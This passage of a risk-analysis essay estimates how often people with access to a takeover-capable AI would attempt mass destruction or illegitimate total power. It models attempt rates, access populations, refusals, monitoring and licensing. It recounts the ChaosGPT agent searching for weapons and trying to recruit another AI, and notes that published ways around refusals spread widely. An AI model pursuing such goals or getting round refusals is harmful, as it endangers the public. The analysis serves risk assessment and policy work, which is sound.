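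That reasoning doesn't apply to anyone who finds ruling others repellent. Their *G* is negative, so no chance of success would tempt them. The number of extra attempts at total power that easier means would produce therefore depends on whether most people don't want it at all or want it only a little. Kallenborn and Ackerman see no reason to assume that a future terrorist leader or "an erratic tech billionaire" would decline to rule the world if they believed it possible.

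Surely far fewer people have a positive *G* for mass destruction. Those who would accept their own ruin have little to lose by failing, so fear of punishment cannot be what holds them back now. The poor chance of success and the work required may be holding them back, and easier means would remove both.

### Means that go unused

Many people already have the means to kill strangers and never use them. In *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss project that gathered views from more than 30 academic institutes, participants remarked that many of the tools of molecular biology had been available for years, but that research had led to only one large-scale misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001. The insider rates in the previous section are also low because almost no one with dangerous access misuses it.

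Cars are a better test because they require no training beyond a driving licence. There are more than a billion motor vehicles in the world, and for decades hardly anyone deliberately drove one into a crowd. In 2014 Islamic State began urging its supporters to do so. In July 2016 a man in Nice killed 86 people with a lorry, and within thirteen months attackers had used vehicles in Berlin, London, Stockholm and Barcelona. Vehicles had not become easier to get, but an organisation had encouraged the idea and one attacker had shown that it worked. The rate of attempts can therefore stay very low for decades even when the means are widely available, and then jump without any new technology.

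Many people have cars they could use to kill strangers, but few do so. This is good evidence that few people want to murder strangers. It is weaker evidence about how many want mass destruction or illegitimate total power, since a car is no use to someone who wants to rule a country or end all suffering by ending the world. A person could think it right to end the world even if they thought killing a dozen people was pointless and wrong.

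Sceptics can also point out that most of those who are willing are incompetent or impulsive. The main bombs at Columbine failed, Aum skipped over technical difficulties, and the plotters in START's data mostly lacked the necessary skills. Impulsive people rarely finish long projects such as weapons programmes. Thomas Simon and colleagues interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston who had survived nearly lethal suicide attempts, for *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters* (2001), and found that 24 per cent had taken less than five minutes between deciding and acting.

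Incompetence and impulsiveness explain well why attempts have been rare, but they give little reason to expect attempts to stay rare. They stop people only when the task demands skill and patience, and a capable AI system would supply both. A plot that takes years gives the plotter time to lose interest and the police time to notice. If a single instruction were enough, a state of mind that now passes in an afternoon could lead to an attempt.

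### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Easier means also change who succeeds. The chain model of biological attack that Sandberg and Nelson (2020) set out in *Who Should We Fear More* works in full like this:

1. An attack consists of a number of steps, *N*, and it fails if any step fails.
2. Each actor has a certain amount of power, meaning resources of all kinds. The chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, so it is close to zero for the weakest actors and close to one for the strongest.
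3. The steps are independent, so an actor with chance *s* at each step completes all of them with chance *s* multiplied by itself *N* times, or *s*^*N*.
4. Power follows a power-law distribution, in which weak actors are extremely common and strong ones extremely rare.
5. Multiplying the number of actors at each level of power by their chance of completing the chain gives the likely source of an attack.

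Sandberg and Nelson conclude that, if an attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be powerful. Weak actors are more numerous, but their lower chance of success compounds with each step an attack requires. If an attack requires few enough steps, the perpetrator is more likely to be weak. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that every actor is malicious and tries once.

| Steps | Successes among 100,000 amateurs (1 in 10 per step) | Successes among 1,000 skilled groups (4 in 10 per step) | Successes among 10 institutions (9 in 10 per step) |
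|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 10 | 26 | 6.6 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 160 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 400 | 9 |

With eight steps, the ten institutions account for nearly nine in ten successes. With four steps, the skilled groups produce the most successes, and with two, the amateurs produce by far the most. Two groups produce equally many successes when the number of steps equals the logarithm of the ratio of their sizes divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their chances per step. For amateurs and institutions, that is log 10,000 ÷ log 9, or about 4.2, so amateurs produce more successes than institutions when there are four steps or fewer. Institutions gain very little from a shorter chain, because they would probably have completed the long one.

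The steps in an attack are seldom equally difficult. When they differ, the hardest one mainly determines who can succeed, according to *Who Should We Fear More*. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in a biological attack is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the ones before it. He thinks AI would not make this step easier, because it depends on information that people must gather from the real world and cannot calculate. If he is right, only well-resourced actors who intend harm could cause a global biological catastrophe, and making the other steps easier would change little.

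Montague's argument does not carry over to takeover-capable AI, which by definition could complete whatever steps a takeover required. The hardest step for a malicious actor would be getting hold of such a system and making it obey. If its developer kept it secure, only insiders, governments and very capable thieves could do that. If the developer published the weights, almost no steps would be left, and the bottom row of the table would be the closest analogy.

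GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a less extreme case, in which help from AI raises the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. A rise like that could come from more people trying or from more of them succeeding. Sandberg and Nelson's model covers only the chance of success and takes the number of actors as given. If easier means also drew in more people, the increase in attempts would multiply the increase in success.

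Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that AI companies pay too much attention to a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and too little to states and terrorist groups. Mauroni quotes their article with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. Nelson's model supports their view if the chain stays long.

### What users have asked AI systems to do

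Hundreds of millions of people already use AI systems, and at least one has told an AI to destroy humanity. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a version of an open-source program that let a language model break a goal into tasks and work through them on its own. The user gave it five goals, including destroying humanity and achieving global dominance. ChaosGPT searched the web for powerful weapons, tried to enlist another AI system, which refused, and posted threats on Twitter until Twitter suspended the account. The user published videos of all this. The episode was almost certainly a stunt, and it reaches only the first rung of the ladder of commitment because nobody could seriously have expected it to work.

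The stunt does show how little effort it takes to give such an instruction. Joke answers only spoil survey results, but a joker who typed the same words into a system that could carry them out would be as dangerous as a fanatic. Most people would presumably stop joking once they knew the system could do it, but some would not believe it and others would be curious.

AI developers publish reports on the malicious users they catch, and these users mostly have familiar aims. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), Google reported that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini models, mainly for research, translation and help with code. OpenAI's June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described ten operations, including online scams, covert political propaganda, espionage and fraudulent job applications. Between February 2024 and October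 2025, OpenAI reported on more than 40 networks. Anthropic's August report covered the extortionist as well as North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at Western companies.

The reports from early 2026 are similar. In February OpenAI described dating scams, fraudsters who posed as lawyers, and a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same month Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges. This was by far the largest operation in any of these reports, and its purpose was commercial.

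None of the users in these cases was seeking mass destruction. Those who came closest to seeking illegitimate total power worked for governments that already face few checks. In OpenAI's October report, for example, users with apparent links to the Chinese government asked for help designing tools to monitor social media.

People planning violence use AI systems too. American investigators said the Palm Springs bomber used an AI chat program to prepare his attack, and Las Vegas police said the same of a soldier who blew up a car outside a hotel in January 2025. Each man was the only person to die in his attack, and many attacks carried out without AI have been about as deadly.

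These reports can't give a reliable rate, because developers choose which cases to publish, and a careful plotter would hide his purpose or use a model that runs on his own computer. An estimate of how many users ask for such help would be more useful. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but the threat reports contain no comparable figure for users who want help with mass killing.

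Suppose a developer with 800 million weekly users, the number OpenAI claimed that month, looked for people seriously seeking mass destruction and found none. If its staff would have noticed only one such person in a hundred, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on their frequency would be about one in 2.7 million users. Even that limit would apply only to the systems the users had at the time. Somebody who wanted to end the world in 2025 had little reason to ask a chatbot to do it, because chatbots were not capable of it.

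## Calculating how many people would try

Two formulas combine the rates in the earlier sections with an access population. Here *N* is the access population and *p* is the attempt rate, the chance that a given member makes a serious attempt in a given year. A serious attempt, the top rung of the ladder of commitment, means that somebody directs the system towards mass destruction or illegitimate total power and expects it to work.

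If *N* people have the means and each makes an average of *p* attempts a year, the expected number of attempts a year is *Np*. A million people with a rate of one in ten million would make 0.1 attempts a year, or one every ten years on average. This holds even if they influence one another, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

The chance of at least one attempt takes four steps:

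1. One person has a chance of 1 − *p* of not trying that year.
2. If people decide independently, the chance that none of the *N* tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*.
3. The chance that at least one tries is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.
4. When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost equal to *e*^(−*p*), where *e* is about 2.718, so the chance is about 1 − *e*^(−*Np*).

With 0.1 expected attempts in a year, the chance of at least one is 9.5 per cent, which is close to 0.1. With one expected attempt, the chance is only 63 per cent, because some years would have two or three attempts and others none. With three, it is 95 per cent. Over *T* years, the expected number of attempts is *NpT* instead of *Np*.

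### Sotos, Cooper and GovAI

John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, has applied this arithmetic to the end of civilisation. He first published his model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), as a solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when they seem to have so many places to arise. He supposes that *N* people have the means to end civilisation and that each does so with probability *p* in any year. The chance that civilisation survives for *T* years is then about *e*^(−*NpT*), which falls to one half at the median lifetime, *T* = 0.69/(*Np*). Half of the remaining civilisations would fall in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes about one in 10^24 would remain.

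In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses the model to calculate that if 3,000 molecular biologists could end civilisation and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation's median lifetime would be 231 years. At the same rate, the median would be 3.8 years if the group were the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015.

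Sotos thinks a rate of one in a million a year is probably too low, but the record suggests it is too high. Airline pilots deliberately crash at about that rate, and none of those pilots is known to have wanted to destroy civilisation. If the rate were the same for 180,000 scientists trying to end civilisation, they would have made about three attempts between 2008 and 2025, and the chance of no attempts would be about 4 per cent. No such attempt is known, though a failed one could have gone unnoticed, as Aum's did in 1990.

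Sotos's *p* also combines trying with succeeding. GovAI's model of lone attackers who try to start an epidemic separates the two. Among people with enough money to try, it estimates that 0.3 per million of the roughly 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology would do so each year, compared with 0.03 per million of the 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering and 0.01 per million of the 200 million others.

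GovAI's first group is close in size to Sotos's 180,000, but would make 0.045 attempts a year compared with his 0.18. GovAI also allows for failed attempts, and puts the chance of an epidemic from all three groups together at 0.15 per cent a year, whereas Sotos's figures give a 16 per cent chance each year that civilisation ends. Most of that hundredfold gap comes from different assumptions about what happens after somebody tries.

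GovAI applies its rates only to the people it expects to be capable of an attack. If the rest of each group were as willing as its capable members, the three groups would make about 2.6 attempts a year, three-quarters of them from the largest and least willing group. START records about 2.4 events a year by lone individuals with CBRN weapons of any kind, and most of those people wanted something much smaller than an epidemic. The estimate may be higher than the record because the police miss many attempts, because GovAI's rates are too high for people without training, or because people who expect to fail seldom start. GovAI assumes that capable AI would double the rates for the two less expert groups.

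Before Sotos, the mathematician Joshua Cooper made a more sweeping argument in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that every species that becomes capable of space travel will soon destroy itself, because some individual will design a pathogen that kills everyone. If eight billion people all had the means, a 95 per cent chance of an attempt within a century would require a rate of only one attempt per 270 billion person-years. No historical record could rule out a rate that low. The argument is weak in assuming that nearly everybody gets the means and that the attempt works. At the same rate, a civilisation that restricted the means to 1,000 people would expect one attempt in 270 million years.

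### Four access populations

The table below gives the chance of at least one attempt in a year for four populations. The first is twenty leaders, perhaps two at each of ten AI developers. The second is 5,000 staff who could change how a system behaves. The third is a million users with licences, and the fourth is 1.2 billion users of a product open to the public, 1.5 times the number OpenAI claimed in 2025. The calculations assume that each person could direct an AI capable of a takeover as they liked.

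| Access population | One in a billion a year (10^−9) | One in ten million (10^−7) | One in 100,000 (10^−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 leaders | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 staff | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 million licensed users | 0.1% | 9.5% | Over 99.99% |
| 1.2 billion public users | 70% | Almost certain (120 attempts expected) | Almost certain (12,000 attempts expected) |

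None of the three rates suits the leaders, so the low figures in their row don't show that they are no danger. The closest comparison for total power is the rate of self-coups by national leaders, about one per 79 leader-years. At that rate, twenty people would have a 22 per cent chance each year of making at least one attempt. A hundredth of that rate may be nearer the truth for executives, and would give a chance of 0.25 per cent a year, still more than ten times the highest figure in the leaders' row. There is no comparable evidence on how often leaders would attempt mass destruction.

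The pilots' rate lies between the second and third columns and gives about 0.45 per cent a year for staff. For mass destruction, the second column or lower seems more reasonable, since no insider in the record had that aim. For total power, staff may be more like their leaders than like pilots, but most have shown less interest in ruling than their leaders have.

The estimate for the public and mass destruction starts from the first column. START's figures give one CBRN event by a lone actor per 1.85 billion person-years, which would mean a 48 per cent chance of at least one a year among 1.2 billion users. Most of those events were much smaller than mass destruction. About one in 55 of the groups that sought CBRN weapons aimed for mass destruction, and if the share is similar among individuals, the chance falls to about 1 per cent a year. Allowing for unrecorded events could raise it to 5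 per cent, which still leaves out people deterred by the difficulty.

The calculation for total power uses much higher rates. The lowest estimate from comparing leaders with other people is that one adult in 10,000 would take total power. If each of them tried once at some point in fifty years, about one adult in 500,000 would try each year. A million licensed users would then make about two attempts a year, and 1.2 billion public users about 2,400. The one in 10,000 figure is partly a guess, but it would have to be more than 2,400 times too high for 1.2 billion users to make fewer than one attempt a year.

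Sotos points out that if everyone has the same rate, the largest group accounts for nearly all the risk. That may not hold here because the rates differ so much. Twenty leaders at the self-coup rate would make as many attempts a year as about 470 million members of the public at START's rate, though the attempts would have different aims.

### When nobody knows the rate

The table treats each rate as known, but estimates for a single population can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Averaging the possible rates and putting the average into the formula can give a badly wrong result.

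Suppose that a million people have access. There is a 10 per cent chance that their rate is 10^−5 a year, and a 90 per cent chance that it is 10^−9. The average rate is about 10^−6, so *Np* is about one, and the formula gives a 63 per cent chance of an attempt within a year. But if the rate is 10^−9, there will almost certainly be no attempt, and that is nine times as likely as the alternative. If the rate is 10^−5, there will almost certainly be several. The real chance of at least one attempt is:

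- 10 per cent × 99.995 per cent, or about 10 per cent, from the high rate;
- 90 per cent × 0.1 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent, from the low rate.

The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 10.1 per cent, about a sixth of the figure calculated from the average rate. The expected number of attempts is one a year either way. Using the average overstates the chance of at least one attempt because nearly all the expected attempts come from the one case in ten where the rate is high, at ten a year.

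Using the most likely rate is worse. A researcher who chose 10^−9 as the best guess would report a 0.1 per cent chance that anyone would try, which is a hundred times too low. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each possible rate and then average the results. As a second example, suppose the rate could be 10^−9, 10^−8, 10^−7, 10^−6 or 10^−5, all equally likely. With a million people, the chances are 0.1, 1, 9.5, 63 and almost 100 per cent, which average about 35 per cent. Using only the middle rate would give 9.5 per cent, and using the average rate would give 89 per cent.

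The same mistake appears in discussions of the Fermi paradox. The Drake equation estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain factors. In the 2018 Slate Star Codex post *SSC Journal Club*, Scott Alexander describes a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord that uses these factors to calculate the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. With a single best guess for each factor, the chance is less than one in a million billion billion billion. Including the uncertainty in the factors raises it to one in three.

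Slate Star Codex gives the example of a coin toss that decides whether there are ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but finding none would not be a paradox, because it would just mean the coin had landed tails. Similarly, someone who expects an attempt every year on average should not be astonished by a decade without one.

GovAI follows this approach by running its model many times with randomly drawn inputs. Its central estimate for the chance of an epidemic is 0.15 per cent, with a 70-fold range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. With capable AI, the range is 0.15 to 13 per cent.

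### Differences between people

Unlike uncertainty about the rate, differences between people in how likely they are to try hardly affect the result. If 100,000 of the same million people are known to have a rate of 10^−5 and the other 900,000 a rate of 10^−9, the first group would make one attempt a year on average and the second almost none. The chance of at least one attempt in a year is then 63 per cent, the same as if everybody had the average rate.

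This example uses the same figures as the previous one, 10 per cent at the high rate and 90 per cent at the low one, but the answer is six times as large. This is because 100,000 people are now certain to have the high rate, whereas in the previous example either everyone had it or nobody did. Researchers therefore need to distinguish estimates that vary because people differ from estimates that vary because of ignorance about everyone. Most of the spread in the earlier sections comes from ignorance. For example, nobody knows whether unrecorded plots outnumber recorded ones, and the answer would change the estimated rate for everyone.

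Sotos uses the same fact to simplify his model. He counts a person with three times the normal rate as three people with the normal rate. By his reckoning, this works as long as nobody's rate exceeds about 0.1 a year. He illustrates an exception with the world's 2,755 billionaires. If each had a one-in-a-million chance a year of ending civilisation, its median lifetime would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15 per cent chance a year, the median would be 4.2 years.

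The formula with the average rate gives too low an answer when a few people are almost certain to try. If one person in a million were certain to try and nobody else would, the average rate would again be 10^−6, but the chance of an attempt would be 100 per cent. For a given average rate, differences between people can only raise the chance of at least one attempt, while uncertainty about a rate they all share can only lower it.

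### A record without attempts

Some populations have no recorded attempts. This does not show that the rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. If the annual rate per person is *p* and the record covers *E* person-years, the chance of seeing no attempts is *e*^(−*pE*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *pE* is about 3, so the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by *E*. The limit given earlier for American nuclear personnel comes from this rule.

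Governments with nuclear weapons are the closest example of a population that has had the means of mass destruction. Ten states, including South Africa, which gave its weapons up, have held them for a combined total of roughly 500 state-years. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in 1945 to win a war, but no government has ever used nuclear weapons to kill a large part of humanity or bring down civilisation. With no such case in 500 state-years, the upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6 per cent per state per year.

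That is a very loose limit. If nine states each had a 0.6 per cent chance of making an attempt in any year, the chance of at least one attempt would be 5 per cent each year and 99.5 per cent over a century. Eight decades without an attempt are therefore compatible with both no risk at all and near-certainty that one will come.

The 500 state-years are also weaker evidence than 500 independent trials, since a leader who has refrained for four years will probably refrain in the fifth. If leaders held office for five years on average, there were about 100 of them, and the limit is 3 per cent per leader. Nuclear-armed leaders also had good reason to refrain, because other states could retaliate. A principal with a takeover-capable AI might expect no retaliation, so the record of nuclear restraint may not apply.

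The record is also better evidence against incompetent attempts at omnicide than against competent ones. If a government had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to count it, so anyone looking at the record would find no successful omnicides. Most failed attempts would leave survivors who could report them.

The record for lone individuals covers many more person-years. The world's adults have lived about 155 billion person-years since 1990, with no known lone attempt at mass destruction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one attempt per 52 billion person-years. At that limit, the chance that any of 1.2 billion users would make an attempt is about 2 per cent a year. If people noticed only one attempt in ten, the limit would be ten times higher. These figures can mislead because nearly all of those adults lacked the means, so the record mostly shows how rarely people attempt mass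 destruction when they can't carry it out.

The exposure should include only the years in which people had the means, or believed they had. Showing that the rate is below one attempt per billion people a year would take three billion such person-years without an attempt. The 5,000 staff would need 600,000 years to accumulate that many, and 1.2 billion public users would need two and a half years. Studying a small, carefully chosen group therefore could not prove that the general public is safe, and a test that could prove it would require giving the public the system first.

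### Repeated years and shared causes

The formula for several years assumes that each year's risk is independent of the last. At an annual rate of one in ten million, the chance that at least one of a million people makes an attempt is 9.5 per cent in one year, 63 per cent in ten years and more than 99 per cent in fifty. The assumption suits a population in which new people keep becoming willing, through despair, conversion or a change in circumstances.

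A yearly rate doesn't suit a fixed group of willing people who act as soon as they can. Bostrom's one in a million is a share of people. Suppose that one person in ten million would try in the first year of having access and that nobody else ever would. A million people would then have a 9.5 per cent chance of containing at least one such person, and that chance would not grow over time unless new people joined. The danger would be concentrated at the start, when the developer has the least experience of what users do.

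Uncertainty about the rate also changes how the chance of an attempt grows over time. In the example where the rate is either 10^−5 or 10^−9, that chance is 10.1 per cent in the first year but only 10.9 per cent over ten years. A single year without attempts would nearly rule out the higher rate, because a year like that would have less than one chance in 20,000 at that rate. The probability of the higher rate would fall from 10 per cent to about one in 200,000.

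This reassurance disappears if the rate changes from year to year. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a shared cause, such as a war, a depression or a new ideology, that raises everybody's rate to 10^−5. The chance of an attempt in one year is still 10.1 per cent, but over ten years it is 65 per cent, because a year without an attempt does not make one less likely the next year. Coups offer some support for a varying rate, since they have been far more common in some years than in others.

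People also copy one another, as the vehicle attacks after Nice suggest. Suppose each attempt inspires half an attempt on average, which inspires a quarter, and so on. The total is then double the number of original attempts, but the chance of at least one attempt is unchanged, because copies happen only after an original. Calculating *p* from the total would therefore overstate that chance. If attempts arrive in clusters of five and average one a year, there is one cluster every five years on average, and the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 18 per cent, rather than the 63 per cent it would be if attempts were independent.

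Decisions can be most strongly correlated within an organisation. Aum Shinrikyo's decision to seek mass destruction was essentially one man's, so the formula should treat the sect as closer to one actor than to 10,000. If an AI developer's staff would act only on their chief executive's orders, *N* for that company is one, and the rate to use is the executive's.

### Refusals and monitoring

If an AI system reliably refused every malicious request, *N* would include only people who could remove the refusals, such as staff with access to training and anyone who had obtained the weights. The number of ordinary users would no longer affect it.

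Imperfect refusals reduce *N* but not to zero. If a system refused 99 per cent of malicious principals every time they asked, *N* would fall from 1.2 billion users to 12 million. If one user in a billion made an attempt each year, the annual chance of an attempt reaching an obedient system would fall from 70 per cent to 1.2 per cent. Refusing 99 per cent of malicious requests is a much weaker safeguard, because people can ask again. Somebody who made 100 requests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. And if one user publishes a way round the refusals, everyone who uses that system can copy it, and *N* may return to 1.2 billion overnight.

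Monitoring acts on people who have already begun. If the developer notices a malicious principal after the first few refusals and closes the account, the remaining 90-odd requests never happen. This doesn't help if the person can open another account, or if the system needs only one instruction.

Licensing reduces *N*, but it can also change *p*. Replacing 1.2 billion public users with a million licensed ones would reduce *N* by a factor of 1,200. If malicious people were ten times as likely as others to seek a licence, and the checks caught none of them, the expected number of attempts would fall by a factor of only 120. Effective checks could instead lower *p*, although airlines' experience suggests that screening people for rare intentions is difficult.

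The formulas can also show how many people could have access at a given risk. To keep the chance of an attempt below 1 per cent a year, *Np* must be no more than about 0.01. That allows ten million people at a rate of one in a billion, 100,000 at one in ten million, and 1,000 at one in 100,000. Keeping the chance below 1 per cent over a decade would cut each number to a tenth. A developer that kept control of its system could start below the number it thought safe and let more people in as evidence accumulated, but one that published the weights could not reduce *N* afterwards, so it would have to be right about *p* before release.
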